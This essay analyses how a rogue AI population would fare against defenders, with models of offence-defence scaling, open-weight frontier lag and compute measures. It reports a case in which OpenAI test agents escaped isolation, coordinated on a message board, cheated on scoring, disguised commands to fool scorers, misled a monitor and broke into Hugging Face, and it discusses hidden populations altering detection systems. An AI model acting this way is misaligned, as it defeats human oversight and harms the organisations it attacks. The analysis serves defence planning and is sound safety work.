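Lanchester's model describes a single battle, but a weak attacker may be able to keep trying. If each of 1,000 independent attempts has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. The calculation is the same as for Bostrom's rare destructive individuals.

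An attacker whose attempts each succeed with probability q needs 1/q attempts on average to succeed once. If each attempt costs c, a success costs about c/q. The effect of the defenders' spending can therefore be measured by how q changes. If spending ten times as much cuts q to a tenth, the expected cost of a success rises tenfold and e is 1. If q falls only to about a third, the expected cost roughly triples and e is about 0.5.

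The calculation is badly wrong when the attempts are not independent. Suppose a method of attack has a 90% chance of being useless and a 10% chance of being sound, in which case each attempt works 1% of the time. The average chance per attempt is still 0.1%, but 1,000 attempts give only about a 10% chance of any success, because if the method is useless, all of them fail. Copies of a single model may well share this sort of weakness.

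Failed attempts also attract attention. If each failure gives the defenders a 5% chance of finding and removing the whole population, the population will make about 20 attempts on average, and its overall chance of success will be about 2%, however many attempts it planned. Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, if it learns from its failures faster than the defenders do. In Anthropic's October 2026 study, copies succeeded more often after earlier copies had left them advice.

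To remove a population that has split into separate cells, the defenders have to find every cell. If they have a 99% chance of finding each of 300 independent cells, their chance of finding all 300 is about 5%. This helps explain why a population might be easy to keep small but hard to remove. A takeover attempt is harder to repeat, because a serious attempt would reveal that the population exists and probably much of what it can do.

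### How defenders close the gaps

So far e has been a constant, but it may change as both sides grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe found two cases in which growth on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

Their simpler case is an invasion. The defender doesn't know where the attacker will strike, so it spreads its troops evenly along a border with ten possible crossing points. The attacker concentrates its troops, but no more than one unit can usefully fight at any point, and it needs a two-to-one advantage to break through. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends it to one point, meets a tenth of a unit and gets 0.8 of a unit through. With two units on each side, 1.2 get through, and with four the figure falls back to 0.8. Once the defender has five units, it can put half a unit at every point and nothing gets through, however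 large the attacking army is.

The same thing happens with software. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users do not. Garfinkel and Dafoe suppose that a system has N undiscovered flaws and that each unit of effort finds one of them at random. The attacker finds A flaws and the defenders find D, which they then fix. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect to have is:

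A × (N − D)/N

To expect one zero-day, the attacker therefore needs an effort of N/(N − D). For a system with 100 flaws, this gives:

| Flaws the defenders find | Attacker's effort for one zero-day | As a percentage of the defenders' effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 50 | 2 | 4% |
| 90 | 10 | 11% |
| 99 | 100 | 101% |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so the defenders' work makes little difference. Finding 50 flaws instead of 10 takes five times the effort but less than doubles the attacker's cost. Later, going from 90 to 99 takes only 10% more effort and multiplies the attacker's cost by ten. In the cost formula, e starts near 0, reaches 1 when the defenders have found half the flaws, and then climbs steeply. The fixed-threshold view is therefore quite accurate early on, but later the defenders do even better than they would under a fixed ratio.

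A very large system takes much longer to reach the favourable part. With 10,000 flaws, a rogue population that puts in 1% of the defenders' effort can expect to have 25 zero-days when the defenders have found half of the flaws. The defenders would have to find about 99% of the flaws to bring the expected number below one, and even a single zero-day in the right place may be enough.

The model makes the strong simplifying assumptions that no new flaws appear while the two sides search, and that what each side finds is independent of what the other finds. In practice, developers add flaws with every update, so defenders have to find them faster than new ones arrive. Eric Rescorla argued in an older analysis that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, which would make defensive searching nearly pointless. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the best available study of rediscovery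 supported his claim, though not conclusively. Their model supports his conclusion when both sides find few flaws, but not when defenders can find most of them.

Automated tools might bring that point closer. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this helps the defenders. A rogue population running on a downloadable model would search with a tool that the defenders also have, and quite possibly had months earlier. The defenders could run the same search first and fix whatever it found. But Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, because more searching by both sides helps attackers at first.

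They identify four conditions that together produce the pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there.
- With enough resources, the defender can fully cover every point.
- With fewer resources, it leaves gaps that the attacker can use.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at even one.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and interceptors stop 90% of them, ten missiles produce one hit and 1,000 produce 100. The ship can't solve this by surrounding itself with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Under the model's formula, an attacker needs about 57 missiles to expect one hit against 100 interceptors, and about 387 against 1,000. That makes e about 0.8, so a larger defence forces the attacker to use more missiles,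 but fewer per interceptor.

### Comparing four kinds of attack

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens and phishing (tricking people into giving away access) to future work. The Effective Altruism Forum post that pointed out how the law restrains defensive AI covers more kinds of threat, though it calls its ratings speculative.

| Kind of attack | The post's rating of the current balance | What it considers most uncertain |
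|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Moderately favours attack | Whether defenders can check software on a large scale, how fast attackers find zero-days, and how quickly people adopt defences |
| Biological | Strongly favours attack | Whether detection can keep up with the creation of new pathogens |
| Persuasion of the public | Unclear, perhaps favours attack | Whether the truth tends to prevail |
| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear | Whether AI can overcome strong convictions, and whether AI advisers can protect people |
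| Physical force | Depends on the situation | How fast defenders can detect attacks, respond and buy equipment |

These ratings describe the balance at one level of resources. They don't show how it would change if the defenders had ten times the resources, and the dispute about thresholds depends on that.

**Hacking.** Recent tests mostly measure the attacker. In Palisade's experiment, newer models succeeded far more often than older ones, but the defences did not improve in response, so e can't be estimated from the results. Estimating it would require an experiment that also gave the defenders more and better agents, then measured how much more effort the attackers needed. The Hugging Face incident involved a real company's defences, but it is one case at one level of defence.

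The clean-up of Mirai, the network of hijacked devices, is a little more informative. Assuming infections disappear at a steady rate, quarantining infected customers raised the share of infections that disappeared each day from about 9% to about 17%. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, this would have nearly doubled the success rate a population needs to grow. The extra effort therefore increased protection, though the figures don't include its cost.

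The exponent probably varies a great deal between targets. Developers of widely used software can fix a flaw once and send the correction to millions of machines, so further spending could in time make attacks on it extremely expensive. But money that a bank spends on security does not protect its customers' cheap televisions and routers, whose makers no longer update them. A population could use those devices to survive even if the bank were almost impossible to break into.

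**Biological attack.** The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money but lacked skill. It released a vaccine strain of anthrax, which is harmless to most people, and the nerve gas it used on the Tokyo underground in 1995 was impure. Capable AI advice might have corrected such mistakes at very little cost. The cost of mounting an attack depends mainly on knowledge, materials and access to a laboratory, none of which are affected by a country's hospitals or army. For this step, e is close to 0 unless the defenders spend money specifically on making it harder, for instance by screening DNA orders.

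Most other spending on biological defence reduces the damage from an attack without changing the attack's cost. If cases double every five days, detecting an outbreak after 30 days instead of 60 means facing one sixty-fourth as many cases. But money can speed up some parts of the response more than others. If a vaccine still took 100 days to develop and produce, one case could grow to about a million in that time at that rate, without other measures. The post suggests vaccines that spread from person to person as a faster defence, but describes legal and public acceptance of them as doubtful.

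Some weapons might also evade people's existing protection. Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. In 2024, a group of scientists recommended in *Science* that nobody create them. Of the four kinds of attack, biological attacks give the most support to a fixed threshold, at least for mass casualties, though it is still uncertain where that threshold lies.

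**Persuasion.** Whether defence grows with the defenders' resources depends on how many people the attacker has to persuade. A campaign to change public opinion competes for attention with governments, newspapers and other campaigns, all of which can also use AI. The attacker needs more resources to reach half the voters if opponents are also spending more, so the ratio form of the contest function seems a reasonable guide, and e may be near 1.

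Recruiting one insider is more like finding a single flaw in software. If 1,000 engineers each have a 0.1% chance of handing over a password to a persuasive agent, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting one. But a company can require two people to approve anything important. If the engineers work in 500 pairs and decide independently, the chance that a given pair both give in is one in a million, so adding a second approver cuts the attacker's chance of success from 63% to about 0.05%. The reduction would be smaller if one employee could win over the other, or if the same false story fooled them both.

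Saturation would mean that everyone had a trustworthy AI adviser that could recognise manipulation. Such advisers may not work well enough to meet the first of Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions. Experiments that measure only how persuasive an AI is can't settle this, because they don't test how well people resist persuasion when they have advisers.

**Physical force.** A war for territory is the closest match to the battles Lanchester described, and the size of each force matters a lot. A rogue population would start without factories, bases or soldiers, and any it acquired would be hard to hide. Here e is probably close to 1, and could be higher where the defenders can cover every approach.

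Attacks on single targets are cheaper. Swarms of cheap drones might overwhelm an expensive ship, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think that growing swarms would probably help the attacker at first. But defending drones can coordinate, hover and deal with several attackers in turn, so they might eventually fill the airspace around a target in a way that missiles can't. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain. A population could also try to hack and take over the defenders' drones, and the physical balance would then depend on the security of the drones' software.

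### One route or several

An attacker who can choose its method will presumably choose the easiest. The forum post's "single domain theorem" is that the whole defence fails if an attacker can win in any one domain that is sufficient for takeover. This is almost true by definition, because it assumes that winning in that domain is enough. It is useful as a warning against averaging defences across domains, because excellent cybersecurity doesn't make up for a lack of biological defence if either kind of attack would be enough.

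Layers of protection help when the attacker has to get past all of them. Five independent layers that each stop 80% of attacks let through only about 0.03%. But if an attacker can try five separate routes, with a 5% chance of succeeding by each, it has a 23% chance of succeeding by at least one. In the post's example of a short path to takeover, an AI escapes from training, persuades someone to copy it to a system connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to fire again. Defenders have a chance to stop it at each step, though an AI that was good enough at persuasion might use that skill to get through several of them.

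Rogue AIs may need to succeed by only one route to cause mass casualties, but they would probably need to succeed by several to achieve a lasting takeover. Suppose that releasing a pathogen requires 10 units of power regardless of what the defenders have, and that winning the physical conflict afterwards requires half as much power as the defenders have. If the defenders have 100 units, the takeover requires 60 in total. If they have 10,000, it requires 5,010, while releasing the pathogen still requires only 10. Even if the pathogen first destroyed half of the defenders' power, the takeover would require 2,510 units, about 250 times as much as releasing the pathogen alone.

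## Whether defenders can use the AI that is counted on their side

The relative rule compares a rogue AI population's power, R, with all the power the defenders have, D, but only the power that defenders can use against the population affects the outcome. If they can use a fraction u of D, the population's effective share is R/(R + uD). A population with 1 unit of power against 99 has a 1% share if the defenders can use everything, about 9% if they can use a tenth, and roughly half if they can use a hundredth.

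For AI, u depends on whether the defenders can access the best systems, deploy them in time, are permitted to let them act, and can trust them. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the defenders' AI power belongs to those who have to fight the population, half of that is ready in time, the rules allow 40% of the remainder to act, and 90% of that is trustworthy. Then u is 9%, and the population's effective share is about 10% instead of 1%, although neither side's chip count has changed. The population's power needs a similar discount if its agents interfere with each other.

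### How capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

A dangerous capability can become common even if the leading developers keep their whole lead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains why with a simple model. Training an AI to a given standard keeps getting cheaper, because chips do more computation per dollar and better algorithms need less computation. The cost of training a program to correctly classify 93% of the images in a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

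As the cost of training falls, more people can afford to train a model of a given standard (the access effect), and everyone, including the biggest spenders, gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). In an invented example, a large developer spends $1 billion on training, a small group spends $10 million, and each dollar buys ten times as much effective training every two years. A dangerous capability requires 100 units of effective training.

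| Units of effective training | Now | In 2 years | In 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Small group | 1 | 10 | 100 |

The small group gains the capability four years after the developer. By then the developer has 100 times as much effective training as the group, the same ratio as at the start. The group can now do something dangerous, which is what matters under a fixed threshold, but the ratio used for a relative threshold hasn't changed. The new capability matters more if the danger is a pathogen that even a much better model can't counter, while the ratio matters more in a long contest between hackers and security teams.

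In this model, the delay in years is the logarithm of the ratio of the two budgets, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which efficiency grows each year. At the same rate of progress, an actor with a ten-thousandth of the developer's budget would trail by eight years.

The model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new techniques, and that people can use only the AI models they train themselves. In reality, large developers have increased their spending faster than others and may keep some discoveries private, both of which lengthen the delay. But when a developer publishes an AI model's weights, anyone can use it without paying to train it. A rogue population's frontier lag would therefore depend mainly on the best AI model it could download or steal.

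Pilz and colleagues also discuss performance ceilings, where a better model is no longer more useful. By the early 2000s, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, which left little room for improvement. If some part of hacking or defence has such a ceiling, the defenders' lead in quality will eventually give them no advantage there, though they could still run more copies. But a small lead can matter a lot where success depends on beating an opponent. In financial trading, for example, a slightly faster program can take most of the profit.

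### Current measures of the lag

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. On the index used for this estimate, which combines many capability tests, the average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Hacking ability matters more for this comparison than general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of two downloadable Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, the second of which Hugging Face later used for its defence. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On longer simulated attacks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. One of these simulations had 32 steps across a company network of about 20 machines, and would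 take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a separate estimate for hacking, based on the newer GLM-5.3.

| Measure | Lag of the best downloadable models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, hacking, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

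The two AISI figures suggest that the gap narrowed between 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI's later figure comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best downloadable model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

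Any of these figures could understate the lag. An analysis on an online forum found that the general gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, although poor hosting of the downloadable models might explain part of the difference. In April 2026, the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether downloadable models will match those advances as quickly as they matched earlier ones.

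Lower prices partly make up for the lag. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A rogue population could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Defenders can run attacks at the same low price to test their own networks.

### What a few months buy

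AISI calls the lag a preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. For example, a software company could fix flaws before a rogue population had a model good enough to find them.

The benefit depends heavily on how quickly people install the fixes. Suppose a company takes two months to find and fix a flaw that affects a million machines, and half of the machines still at risk receive the fix each month after that. If the rogue population lags seven months behind, about 31,000 machines are still exposed when it catches up. If it lags four months behind, 250,000 are. With that four-month lag, all one million would still be exposed if the company took four months to produce the fix.

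According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Delangue is more likely to be right about software that one supplier updates for everybody, and Papadatos about organisations that have to test each change on old equipment before installing it.

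A defender can therefore have a frontier lag too. A hospital that adopts new defences nine months after they become possible is behind a rogue population that uses a four-month-old model, even if the world's leading laboratories are in the hospital's country.

### Who gets the strongest systems

In 2026, developers restricted access to their best hacking systems to keep them from attackers. OpenAI, for example, gave only a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's full abilities. Official evaluators such as AISI have also tested leading closed models. But a small group of testers can't protect every bank and hospital directly. They can do the most good by finding flaws in widely used software, and its users still have to install the fixes.

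Ordinary customers get versions of AI models with filters that block dangerous requests, and these filters can also block people defending themselves. Hugging Face discovered this in July 2026, when its staff tried to analyse an intrusion using frontier models accessed over the internet. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the work involved submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and that the providers' filters, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, rejected them. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had first tried a model from one of the leading American developers.

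Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The model helped the company reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days, using more than 17,000 recorded events. Running it locally also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and check such a model before they need it, but does not argue that developers should remove their filters.

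The attackers were using an unreleased OpenAI model, but Hugging Face did not know this at the time. The attacking agents therefore had the frontier system and the defenders had a downloadable one, the reverse of what the relative view assumes. The defenders still understood the attack and removed the intruders, which suggests that analysing logs does not require a model as good as the attacker's, though finding the flaws before the agents did might well have required one.

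Developers could reduce this problem by approving security teams in advance and giving them accounts with fewer filters. A rogue population could steal those accounts, so the gain depends on how well the teams protect their credentials. Restrictions on closed models also don't affect downloadable ones. The White House's voluntary framework includes reviews of some closed frontier models for hacking risks, but The Next Web reports that it does not yet cover open models, which a rogue population could obtain most easily.

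### The Hugging Face attack

The attack began in OpenAI tests of its models' hacking ability. The company had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents met on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack. They were mostly looking for information about how the test was scored, to help them cheat on tasks that were often impossible.

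OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. The dates below come from two OpenAI accounts of its own investigation, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the board, but they decide not to stop the test |
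| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and build a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, which it had detected earlier that week |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation |
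| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and begins to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the remaining uses of the main model and its relatives |

Hugging Face detected the attack within about five days, but nobody identified the attackers until nine days after the break-in began. OpenAI made the connection when it found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, so both companies were evidently looking at the same incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs before the attack. OpenAI's frontier AI was of little use to the defence while the company's staff did not understand what they were seeing.

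These agents were much easier to stop than an independent rogue population would be. They ran on OpenAI's computers, so they did not have to find or pay for their own, and OpenAI could stop the tests and cut off access to the model's weights. Even so, a last, little-used version of the model was not found and shut down until nine days after the first containment measures. An independent population would have copies on many people's machines, with no central record of where they were.

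The tests also limited how long each agent could run. Wijk and colleagues found that many runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators they had identified. This contributed to a sharp fall in activity against Hugging Face, so the defenders' efforts don't fully explain why the attack faded. A population that controlled its own computers would not have faced these limits.

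The 700 agents' coordination was impressive but uneven. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Others duplicated work, ignored requests to pause or blocked one another's access to machines they had taken over. The group was therefore less than 700 times as powerful as one agent, at least for the parts of the attack that required agents to take turns. It may have been more than 700 times as powerful for other parts, since Wijk and colleagues doubted that even a long-running agent of similar ability could have reached some of the group's results alone.

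Detection can take far longer than it did here. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. A seven-month delay would cover the whole frontier lag that AISI measured for hacking, so a downloadable model could match the intruder's abilities before anyone discovered the intrusion.

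Anthropic then used AI to search much more widely. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no further incidents as serious. People could not have read so many records. A similar search for an independent population would be harder, because its records would belong to thousands of organisations or would not exist.

### Permission to act

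Defenders with good AI may still be unable to let it do much. Pilz and colleagues point out that an AI protecting a network might need access to sensitive systems and permission to make immediate decisions without a person checking them. Protecting people from manipulation could mean reading their private messages. Large developers may also have little commercial reason to build such defences, so governments might have to pay for them.

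The alert on 27 June shows how much the power to act can matter. OpenAI's monitoring tool worked, and the staff on duty correctly traced the activity to the hacking test, but they judged that they didn't need to stop the test. An automatic system that stopped any test producing such an alert would have interrupted the agents two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, but it would also have stopped harmless experiments. If 1% of 10,000 harmless runs set off false alarms, for example, researchers would lose 100 runs and have a strong incentive to weaken the system.

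It is easier to give defenders authority over a company's own tests than over other people's machines. A rogue population can spread while courts and governments decide whether defenders may enter private computers to remove it. Arranging approval before an attack would increase u more than giving defenders a better model that has to wait for approval.

### Whether the defending AI is trustworthy

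Before July 2026, someone estimating the balance of power would have counted OpenAI's agents on the defenders' side, because OpenAI owned them and the computers they used. They ended up on the attacking side without escaping to other hardware. Wijk and colleagues found that, of 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, over 90% quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined to help the group.

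This doesn't mean that 90% of defending agents would change sides in a war with a rogue population. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards for the tests and told the agents to hack. The 533 were only those that found the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. OpenAI believes that the protections in its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. The result is still worrying because agents accepted goals from other agents, and a rogue population could send messages to defending systems too.

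If many defending agents run on the same model, they may all fail together. Suppose a rogue population has 1% of total power, AI makes up 80% of the defenders' power, and all of that AI uses one model with a 5% chance of joining the population. If the model joins, the population's share rises to about 80%. If the defenders instead divided their AI equally among four independent models, each with the same 5% chance, one defection would raise the share to only about 21%. The chance of at least one defection would rise to about 19%, but the defenders would be much less likely to lose most of their power.

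Defenders can use one AI to check another, though the checker may be misled. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards. These would have caught two of the three incidents Anthropic examined most closely. They missed the third, which involved Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in its own tests.

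Records of what agents do can also be false. Wijk and colleagues found agents disguising one command as another in about 7% of the transcripts they assessed. The cases were small, and the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, but the same method would mislead a person reading the log. Monitors that collect their own records from the network would be harder to deceive in this way.

The most serious failure would be a rogue population hidden inside a leading laboratory. One of the investigators later wrote that frontier agents would probably be able to set up a lasting, secret operation of this kind within six months. It would use the laboratory's chips, which would largely remove the compute handicap described earlier, and it could bring in newer models as they appeared, so it would have no frontier lag. It might also alter the systems meant to detect it. Defenders could not safely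 respond by giving the laboratory's newest AI more authority.

### If the laboratories slow down

A careful response to these problems could temporarily weaken the defenders. After the attack, OpenAI stopped work with the main model involved and delayed some of its frontier training. Pilz and colleagues had noted that the gap between leading developers and others could narrow if the leaders put safety ahead of new capabilities. If all the leading developers paused while a rogue population kept improving, its lag behind them would shrink.

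How quickly the population caught up would depend on who else had paused. Suppose it starts four months behind, measured in months of normal progress. If developers of downloadable models continued at the normal rate, the population could use their work and catch up in four months. If those developers stopped too, the population would have to do its own research. At a tenth of the normal rate, it would need 40 months, and a one-year pause would only reduce its lag from 4 months to 2.8. A pause that included downloadable models would therefore be much safer than one that applied only to the leading laboratories, unless the population was very good at research.

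In the 2024 debate about replication, the critic argued that a world able to agree on a big slowdown could also agree to severely restrict rogue agents. Ryan Greenblatt accepted that this would reduce the risk, but expected that cutting the agents off completely would be considerably harder than slowing the laboratories. He roughly estimated that quite powerful AI at large would make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. If he meant a proportional reduction, a slowdown with a 50% chance of success would instead have a 40% chance.

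A slowdown is easier than complete removal, because it requires control over only a few companies with enormous data centres, while removal requires control over every office or rented server that might hide a copy. Throttling the rogue population is also easier than removing it, because governments only have to keep it from buying many chips. Throttling may be enough to prevent a takeover if power depends on scale, but it wouldn't be enough if a few hidden copies could already help someone make a pandemic pathogen.

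Governments can also pause the training of new models without switching off the ones that defenders already use. According to a participant in a Washington scenario exercise based on AI 2027, the players shut down AI around the world after a system went rogue, but this took them a few months. By then a very capable copy was hiding on a few computers, and the players had turned off every AI that might have competed with it. They largely agreed that they had lost. The exercise is weak evidence about what would happen, because it relies on the players' judgement about an imagined superintelligence, but switching off defensive systems too would be an easy mistake to repeat in an emergency. A government planning a pause could decide in advance which defensive systems would keep running, who would operate them and how often someone would check that they were still under control.

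## Which units make the comparison meaningful

Comparing a rogue AI population with its defenders requires a unit of power, and the choice of unit can change which of two populations ranks as more powerful. A population spread over ten million hijacked television boxes could have more copies than one running on 50,000 data-centre chips, yet produce far less work. Every unit leaves something out, and how much this matters depends on which outcome defenders are worried about.

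### How scholars measure the power of states

Political scientists have long had the same difficulty comparing countries. A common measure is the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a country's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. On this index, the Soviet Union was still ahead of the United States in the late 1980s, shortly before the Soviet Union collapsed.

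In 2018, the political scientist Michael Beckley objected that such totals leave out costs. A country can compete with others using only what remains after it feeds its people, pays for industrial inputs, and polices and protects its territory. Nineteenth-century China had a larger economy than Britain but lost wars to it, partly because so much of China's output was used to keep a huge, poor population alive. Beckley's proxy for net power is GDP multiplied by GDP per person, since richer populations usually have more left over.

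Suppose country A has a billion people who each produce $1,000 a year, and country B has 50 million who each produce $16,000. A has the larger GDP, $1 trillion to B's $0.8 trillion. But if everyone needs $800 a year for basic necessities, A has $200 billion left and B has $760 billion, nearly four times as much. By Beckley's proxy, which multiplies GDP by GDP per capita, B is about 13 times as powerful as A. The proxy gets the order right here but exaggerates the gap, so it is better for ranking countries than for measuring how far apart they are.

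AI agents need chips and electricity, and a rogue population also has to stay hidden and replace the machines it loses. A million weak copies that spend nearly all their time on these needs would resemble a populous country that consumes everything it produces. We have less need for a proxy here, because we can estimate the resources and time these needs take up and subtract them.

### Chips and their rental price

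H100-equivalents are the most convenient unit. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains the calculation, which compares the peak number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on low-precision numbers) that each chip can do in a second. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a population with 50,000 H100-equivalents might have 50,000 H100s or about 22,000 TPUv7s.

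According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were in operation if data centres take three months to put a new chip into service, or about 12 million if they take six. A rogue AI population with 50,000 H100-equivalents would have 0.25% of the chips sold, or between 0.31% and 0.42% of those in operation.

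World AI compute tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. If that happens, a rogue population running on 50,000 H100-equivalents will have only about 0.1% of the world's operating AI compute by the end of 2026. That is still a lot in absolute terms. It is half of the roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents on which OpenAI ran its research and its own products at the end of 2023, and 3% of the roughly 1.7 million it had two years later.

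Peak operations are an imperfect guide to useful work. Epoch AI notes that chips have different strengths and weaknesses, which a single figure doesn't show. A chip may spend much of its time waiting for data from memory or another machine, and this is a bigger problem when the machines are scattered. If the population's 50,000 chips were in 300 hidden offices and a company's were in one building, the company would probably get more useful work from the same number of chips, particularly when training new models.

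Money is a broader measure than chips because it can also pay for laboratory work, lawyers or a warehouse. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, renting 50,000 for a year costs $876 million. World spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, so the population's rent would be about 0.09% of that. OpenAI's plan to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 is a better comparison, because the $1 trillion buys equipment that lasts for several years, while rent pays for one year's use. The population's rent would be slightly less than 2% of OpenAI's planned spending.

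Money is a flawed unit because prices change. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the annual cost of renting the same 50,000 chips would rise from $876 million to about $1.14 billion, though the chips would do no more work. A population with a fixed annual budget of $876 million could then rent only about 38,500 chips.

A dollar also doesn't buy everyone the same things. A cloud company may refuse to serve a customer who can't pass an identity check, and stolen cryptocurrency may be hard to spend. If the agents earn their money by selling useful work, their customers benefit too. The population's income then overstates how much it has gained relative to everyone else, whereas a dollar it steals makes the victim a dollar poorer.

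### From chips to skilled work

Chips matter because of the work AI can do on them. We can estimate this work from the number of tokens they produce, although the result depends on several guesses. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic, in an experiment with cheap television boxes, estimated that 133,000 copies of a 26-billion-parameter Google model, each producing 0.39 tokens a second, would match roughly 40 H100s. One H100 would then produce about 1,300 tokens a second in total across all the copies of that model it was running.

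A model that can do skilled work would probably be larger and slower. The table converts 50,000 H100s to labour, using invented figures for everything except the starting rate.

| Quantity | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The model needs ten times as much compute for each token, so a chip produces 130 a second | 6.5 million tokens a second |
| Copies | Each copy produces 50 tokens a second | 130,000 copies at once |
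| Work | An hour of a skilled person's work takes 100,000 tokens, including mistakes | 234,000 hours of work every hour |
| Workers | A full-time worker does 2,000 hours a year, while the chips never stop | about 1 million workers |

The result is very sensitive to the third assumption, the number of tokens an hour of skilled work takes. If it took a million tokens, the population would be equivalent to 100,000 workers, and if it took 10,000, to ten million. But the population's share of the world's AI labour would be the same in either case. Under the original assumptions, all 16 million operating chips would be equivalent to about 330 million workers, and the population would account for 0.31% of them. The share changes only if the assumptions differ between the population and the rest of the world's AIs, for example if one has a better model or keeps its chips busier.

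A rogue population would probably use an older or weaker model than the best defenders use, so its labour needs a quality discount. The size of the discount depends on the task. Suppose the frontier model completes each step of a task correctly 95% of the time and the older one 85%, and neither can recover from a mistake. The older model would then succeed about 89% as often as the frontier model on a one-step task, but only about a third as often on a ten-step task.

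| Length of task | Frontier model succeeds | Older model succeeds | Frontier advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 95% | 85% | 1.1-fold |
| 10 steps | 60% | 20% | 3-fold |
| 50 steps | 7.7% | 0.03% | 260-fold |

On ten-step tasks, the population's million workers do only as much work as about 340,000 frontier workers, so its share of AI labour falls from 0.31% to about 0.1%. On 50-step tasks, its share is about 0.001%. At sending scam emails, its workers may be almost as effective as frontier workers.

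More attempts can make up for lower quality when failures do little harm to the agents and they can tell which attempt worked. An older model could try a 50-step coding task 260 times for every attempt by the frontier model, and keep the version that passed the test. But somebody would notice if it tried to break into a monitored bank 260 times. And if a task is beyond the older model, no number of copies will help, so a multiplier can't express the difference between the two models.

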